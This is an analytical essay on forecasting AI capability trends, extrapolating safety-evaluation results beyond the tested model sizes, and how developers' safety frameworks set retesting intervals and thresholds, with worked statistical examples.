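Ramez Naam bases his argument on what AI companies report about their own work. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the models' tools.

For comparison, he uses a rule of thumb that links METR's horizons to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Among models with measured horizons, the 80% horizon doubled with every five additional points on the index. Applied to the newest models, the rule gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is itself an extrapolation, because it assumes the link still holds for models METR's suite can't measure.

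The gap has several plausible sources. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and ordinary work. A program has to be able to score the answer, which leaves little room for open-ended problems. The tasks involve no other agents, seldom require a model to use a limited resource sparingly, and rarely penalise mistakes. Human times also differ, because METR times programmers with general skills, while an expert who knows the code might be up to ten times as fast. A full tenfold difference would shrink Naam's 33-fold gap to about threefold.

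A constant gap would also matter less than it seems, since a factor of 33 is only five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for research tasks that agents completed on their own, and these rates rose quickly over a slightly longer period.

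| Human work required | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A rough calculation suggests how both descriptions could be true. It places each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draws the kind of curve METR uses through the two success rates for each month. The 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months. But the October curve is flatter, so the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. On this reading, models improved at long tasks much faster than they became reliable on short ones.

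The 80% figures here extend a line through two points to tasks a tenth as long, so they are weak evidence by themselves. Their closeness to Naam's 16 minutes may be luck. The 50% figures require much less extrapolation. They put OpenAI's internal horizon well below METR's, with a growth rate not far from METR's.

The average also combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A change in what researchers delegate could therefore move the average even if the models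 stayed the same. If researchers delegate harder tasks as agents improve, the success rate will understate the improvement.

Benchmark horizons can also be too short. Cotra mentions a web browser and a C compiler that agents built from very precise specifications. These would take people weeks or months to build, and she puts the horizon for such work at more than a hundred hours. The length of task a model can handle seems to depend heavily on how precise the specification is, which METR's chart doesn't show.

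### Deciding whether a trend has changed slope

Evaluators sometimes have to decide whether the latest results still fit the earlier trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses this question with data from inside the company. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

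Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's internal index of benchmark results was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the whole interval is above 1, this is good evidence that the index rose faster, but it doesn't show whether the slope changed or the index made a single jump.

Suppose an index used to gain one point a month. The table compares a one-off jump of six points, after which the old pace resumes, with a lasting increase to two points a month.

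| Months since the change | Total gain after a one-off jump | Total gain at double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 9 | 15 | 18 |
| 12 | 18 | 24 |

At six months, a single jump and a lasting speed-up look identical, and only results from later models can show which one happened. According to Zvi, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue for a jump at Claude Mythos with no change of pace before or after it. But the newest points, which came from unreleased models (three, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*), kept climbing along the steeper line. Including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up only from about 1.7 to 1.9, well within the interval, but it made a single jump much less plausible.

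The result also depends on the pace of growth before the change. METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was a quarter faster than in those years, a 1.9-fold speed-up becomes about 1.5-fold. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work.

Outsiders can't examine most of the argument. METR had access to internal data and staff from August to October, but Anthropic could redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

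How far anyone can extend the steeper line depends on its cause. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up, with wide uncertainty, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and rules out faster growth in computing power. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Naam is less convinced. He notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors and cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the gain.

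METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Even the steeper line will underestimate progress if better models keep speeding up the work on their successors. But if Anthropic was mostly catching up, its models will fall below that line once it has caught up.

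## What evaluators can do when a trend leaves the tested range

Evaluators usually can't tell beforehand whether a particular trend will hold. They can still show readers how much of a claim is measurement and how much is extrapolation, and they can decide when to test again.

### Steps in the analysis

Evaluators can get a more reliable trend by testing as many sizes as possible within one model family. This keeps differences between developers from looking like an effect of size, and closely spaced sizes make it easier to spot a change in the trend's direction. An evaluator who had tested only the smallest and largest PaLM models on Modus Tollens would have missed the 8-billion-parameter model's score of zero. If a family has few sizes, evaluators can also test copies saved partway through training. But the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (September 2023), the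 company's rules on testing for dangerous capabilities, warned that such copies may lack later fine-tuning and that performance may not rise evenly with compute during a training run.

Evaluators can check whether a curve predicts more than the data it was fitted to by leaving the largest model out of the fit and then predicting its score. They should then refit the curve with that model included, because it has the most influence on forecasts further beyond the tested range.

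If evaluators record their prediction before measuring, as Wu and Wei did for safety probes, they can't later pick whichever formula happens to match. The record should include the curve, the tolerance and the result that would count as a failure. It should also include a forecast of no change, because a trend that isn't more accurate than that forecast hasn't yet been useful.

Evaluators can fit several curves of different shapes to the same results, because an error band around a single curve understates the uncertainty. At least one of the curves should level off, and at least one should be able to reverse direction. Evaluators should report the lowest and highest forecasts, because an average of the two would hide how far apart they are.

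Evaluators should report results for each task alongside the average, because the average can hide a reversal in one of them. Suppose a test has four tasks with equal numbers of questions, and the rates of harmful answers go from 2%, 8%, 8% and 10% in one model to 5%, 6%, 6% and 7% in the next. The average improves from 7% to 6%, but the rate on the first task more than doubles. With 250 questions per task, that rise is about 1.8 standard errors. It could be due to chance, particularly if the evaluators looked through many tasks to find it, so they should retest that task with new questions before calling the rise a reversal.

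Finally, evaluators should state the tested range next to every claim, or readers will apply the claim to models and uses that nobody tested. The range includes more than model size, since a result may hold only for one language, one reasoning budget, one kind of further training, or one attempt per question.

### A worked report

Suppose evaluators measure a harmful behaviour in four models from one family, with 1, 3, 10 and 30 billion parameters. They ask each model 1,000 questions and get harmful answers to 12%, 9%, 7% and 6% of them. The rate falls at every step, but by less each time. The developer wants to know what the rate will be for its next model, with 100 billion parameters, and for one with 3 trillion, a hundred times the largest size tested. The developer has an internal rule that the rate must be below 5%.

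Four curves fit the measurements to within half a standard error.

| Curve | Fitted rates for the four models | 100 billion | 3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law falling towards zero | 11.6, 9.3, 7.3, 5.8 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Power law with a floor of 4.5% | 12.0, 9.0, 7.0, 6.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Power law with a floor of 5.5% | 12.0, 8.8, 7.1, 6.3 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Quadratic in the logarithm of size | 12.0, 9.1, 6.9, 6.0 | 6.1 | 12.5 |

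*Harmful answers, in per cent.*

The quadratic reaches its lowest point at about 50 billion parameters and then rises. The rise comes from the choice of curve and isn't evidence that the behaviour will get worse. The table includes the quadratic because the four measurements can't rule it out.

Holding out the 30-billion-parameter model doesn't show which curve to use. When evaluators fit only the three smaller models, a power law towards zero predicts 5.4%, a power law with a fitted floor predicts 5.9%, and a quadratic predicts 6.4%. All three predictions are within one standard error (0.75 points) of the measured 6%. The no-change forecast of 7% is only 1.3 standard errors away, so this check can't show that extrapolating the trend is more accurate than assuming no change.

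The evaluators could then write:

> Harmful answers fell from 12% to 6% as model size rose from 1 to 30 billion parameters, in four models from one family with the same further training. Each model answered 1,000 English questions once. Four curves that fit these results equally well forecast a rate between 4.5% and 6.1% at 100 billion parameters, if the developer trains that model in the same way. A new test of 1,000 questions could differ from the true rate by about 1.5 points through chance alone. The data also can't exclude a sharp reversal between 30 and 100 billion, which could put the rate above the forecast range. At 3 trillion parameters, a hundred times the largest size tested, the curves range from 2.3% to 12.5%, so the data support no forecast. No tested model had a measured rate below the 5% threshold. The curves cross it at about 60 billion parameters, at about 300 billion,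 or never, so only a test can show that a model meets it.

The paragraph on the 100-billion model gives a range and a condition, which is enough for planning. Three of the four forecasts are above 5%, so the developer should budget for extra safety training. The paragraph on 3 trillion parameters gives the range of the curves only to explain why there is no forecast. If the evaluators had published only the first curve, they would have reported 2.3%, and no one could have told from the fit that this figure was unreliable.

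A measured rate just under 5% wouldn't be enough either. If the true rate were exactly 5%, a test of 1,000 questions would quite often find 45 harmful answers or fewer. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the evaluators need to find at most 38. With 10,000 questions, they could make the same claim with up to 463 harmful answers, or 4.6%. The developer should know these limits before choosing the size of the test.

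### Retesting intervals and margins in developers' frameworks

Companies that train the largest models publish frameworks stating which capabilities would call for stronger safeguards. In these frameworks, the companies have had to address how far a test result applies, because a model may become dangerous between tests. Around the time of the UK's AI safety summit in 2023, Anthropic said it planned to test at regular intervals of compute scaling and attach a response to each result.

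Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is roughly the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with its older methods. The company also aimed to make its tests sensitive enough to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would appear.

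Suppose a model at effective compute C falls just short of triggering the test. The next test comes at 4C, and the danger should not appear before 6C. This leaves a 1.5-fold margin in compute for training that continues while staff run the tests. If developers scale data in proportion to parameters, quadrupling compute doubles the model's size. The developer in the worked example would have to stop and test six times on the way from 30 billion to 3 trillion parameters.

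The policy also required the company to pause training and investigate if a model triggered a test before the safeguards for the next level were ready. If the test proved too cautious, the company would write a new one. If the model was close to the dangerous level, the company would keep training paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. Staff would also forecast the model's capabilities before each training run, but only to inform executives and the board.

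The sixfold margin was itself an extrapolation. Evaluators can't know that a test triggers at a sixth of the dangerous compute unless they know how the capability grows between those two points. In its review of the first year, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin and could not confidently predict the margin with its techniques. The company had relied on observation and rough estimates, which it considered a minimal risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

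Version 2.0, in October 2024, therefore dropped the fixed margin. It kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the calendar interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to test often rather than well. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a quick preliminary check established whether a model had gained a factor of four in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or whether six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. If so, staff had to show in a full assessment that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If they couldn't, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. As part of the assessment, staff also had to forecast informally how the model would score at the next round. For a model just below a threshold, the officer in charge could allow less than a fourfold increase before the next test.

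Requiring a company to show that a model is safe partly replaces a numerical margin, because uncertainty then leads to more protection. But the protection depends on how honestly and how often the company applies this requirement. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the promise to run preliminary checks "routinely" was too loose and proposed a firm six-month limit. The post also criticised tests that had failed to bring out the models' full abilities. An Anthropic employee replied that the shortfall had been significant but that the models were too far from the thresholds for it to matter. That argument works only while the distance is large, and the tests are supposed to measure that distance.

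Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) rewrote the framework in February, replacing scheduled assessments with Risk Reports, which cover the company's deployed models and appear every three to six months. Anthropic wrote that it could no longer specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold, and asked instead for a strong argument in each case. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, has no compute trigger, but it requires a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed.

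| Version | What prompts a new assessment | Margin before a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Fourfold effective compute, or three months | Sixfold effective compute |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | No fixed size, with informal forecasts up to the next round |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Three to six months, a significantly more capable release, or a riskier internal model | No fixed size, argued case by case |

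Anthropic's commitment to pause also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of the policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Under version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delay for the most capable models only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when its competitors have all adopted strong protections.

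Two other developers also used effective compute in their early frameworks. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The three companies' different multiples (two, four and six) suggest that they set these intervals by judgement. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets no interval. Developers that sign it choose and justify their own trigger points, which they may define by time, training compute, inference compute or user access. They also estimate when a model will exceed the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and state their assumptions. Their criteria for acceptable risk must include a safety margin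 in case tests understate a model's abilities or the model is improved after testing.

### A threshold crossed by forecast

A framework can also use a forecast as a trigger. One threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model generation can cross it when the company observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the earlier rate, if automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase and further acceleration seems likely.

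According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic first warned in its stock-market filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment on 10 November 2026, the company stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the documentation for its newest released model, dated 9 November, it had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

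Waiting for measured proof of a lasting speed-up would have taken longer, and security measures may also take months to build. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the amendment, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rule that required an observed doubling might therefore have triggered months late.

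A threshold based on expectations is harder for outsiders to check, especially if its definition changes. In February the threshold referred to making two years' worth of 2018–2024 progress in one year. In April Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes. There were reasons for these changes, and Anthropic concedes that the threshold has been difficult to define. But a forecast made under February's wording can't be scored against July's until people agree on what the threshold meant. A developer can avoid this problem by recording, with each forecast, the exact index, the baseline and the date by which it should come true.

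Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Stating this kind of limitation is also good practice, but it would be more useful with a number, such as the largest increase in effective compute since the last full set of tests.

### A false alarm against a missed reversal

A retest can lead evaluators to mistake noise for a reversal or to miss a real one. In the worked example, suppose the developer trains a 60-billion-parameter model as an intermediate step. The four curves forecast that it will answer between 5.0% and 6.0% of questions harmfully. If the evaluators ask 1,000 questions and decide beforehand how many harmful answers will count as a break in the trend, that threshold determines the chance of each error.

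| Alarm at this many harmful answers | Chance of a false alarm if the true rate is 6% | Chance of catching a rise to 8% | Chance of catching a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10% | 89% | Over 99% |
| 76 | 2% | 70% | Over 99% |
| 82 | Under 1% | 42% | 98% |

The right row depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm only means asking another 10,000 questions, a 10% chance of a false one is acceptable, and the limit of 70 is sensible. If an alarm stops a training run, the developer may want the second test to confirm it first. Using more questions from the start reduces both errors.

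The costs also depend on the direction of the trend. When a reassuring trend leads a developer to skip a test or a safeguard, an error leaves users exposed, and nobody may notice until someone comes to harm. When a worrying trend leads it to add a safeguard, an error wastes money and time, but the next test will reveal it. Let F be the cost of a precaution, M the harm it would prevent if the reassuring forecast is wrong, and q the chance that the forecast is wrong. The precaution pays if

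q·M > F

If a retest costs $1 million and a missed reversal would cost $50 million, the retest is worth its cost whenever the chance of a reversal is above 2%, assuming the retest would catch it. At the invented rate used earlier of one break per four orders of magnitude, the chance of a break over a tenfold step was 22%. Even if only one break in ten were a harmful reversal, the chance of one would still be above 2%, so the retest would be worthwhile.

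A worrying trend can justify an easy, reversible precaution on fairly weak evidence, but a reassuring trend shouldn't replace a measurement. Because a trend may break beyond the tested range, evaluators have reason to test a model even when it looks safe. The same possibility is a poor reason to relax about a model that looks dangerous.

This asymmetry has limits. Deleting a model's weights can't be undone, so a forecast alone rarely justifies it. Staff also learn to ignore alarms after repeated false ones, and money spent on a risk that never appears isn't available for one that does. Anthropic also argues that a developer that pauses alone may let companies with weaker protections set the pace and may lose its ability to do safety research. That argument raises F for a long pause, but hardly for a week of extra tests.

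The developer also bears most of the losses from a false alarm, while users and the public may bear most of the harm from a missed reversal. A company that considers only its own losses will test too seldom, even if its forecasts are honest. This is the best argument for letting someone outside the company set the alarm level or check it. Version 3.4 goes part of the way by requiring an outside review of a Risk Report when the report covers models past the AI research threshold and its public version leaves out important information.

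### Slow tests and changing training methods

Developers object that thorough retesting takes too long, and Anthropic's experience partly supports them. Under the three-month rule, one round of tests finished three days late because the teams wanted to improve it, and some tests still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. A rushed test that wrongly reassures people can do more harm than a late one.

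Testing in stages solves much of this problem. The 2023 policy allowed evaluators to start with a simple multiple-choice test and run expensive tests only if the model did well on it. The same approach can work for harmful behaviour if evaluators ask every new version a few hundred fixed questions and run the full set after a surprising result. But the quick test has to measure that behaviour. A preliminary check of general capability, like the one in version 2.2, could easily miss a chatbot that has become more willing to agree with false claims without becoming more capable.

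A second objection is that compute is a poor trigger when training methods change. Anthropic's recent acceleration is good evidence for this objection. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A trigger based on raw compute would therefore have missed the change.

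Effective compute was meant to solve this by counting better methods as well as more operations. In an example from version 3.4, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A fourfold trigger on raw compute would not go off that year, while one on effective compute would go off once. But evaluators calculate effective compute from a fitted scaling trend, so it becomes unreliable when that trend bends, which is when they need it most. It also leaves out much of what happens after pretraining, which is why Anthropic has paired its compute trigger with a calendar limit since the first version.

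A fixed interval between tests covers a larger increase in effective compute as progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months. At double that pace, which Anthropic equates with 81-fold growth a year, it triples in three months and grows ninefold in six, exceeding the sixfold margin of 2023. A developer that believes its pace of progress has doubled should therefore at least halve the time between tests, or accept having to extrapolate each result twice as far on a logarithmic scale.

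Each kind of trigger misses something, so evaluators are better off using several and testing when any one of them is reached. For behaviour, the most useful trigger is probably a change in training. Training on a few hundred examples can greatly reduce sycophancy while adding almost nothing to a model's compute, and other examples might increase it with as little compute. The developer knows when it changes the training data, the reward, the tools or the reasoning budget, and it can rerun the short test each time. Outside evaluators know only if the developer tells them, so an agreement on testing should require it to report these changes. Without those reports, outsiders can still run a fixed set of questions on the public version every week, but they will detect a shift only after people have used the new model.
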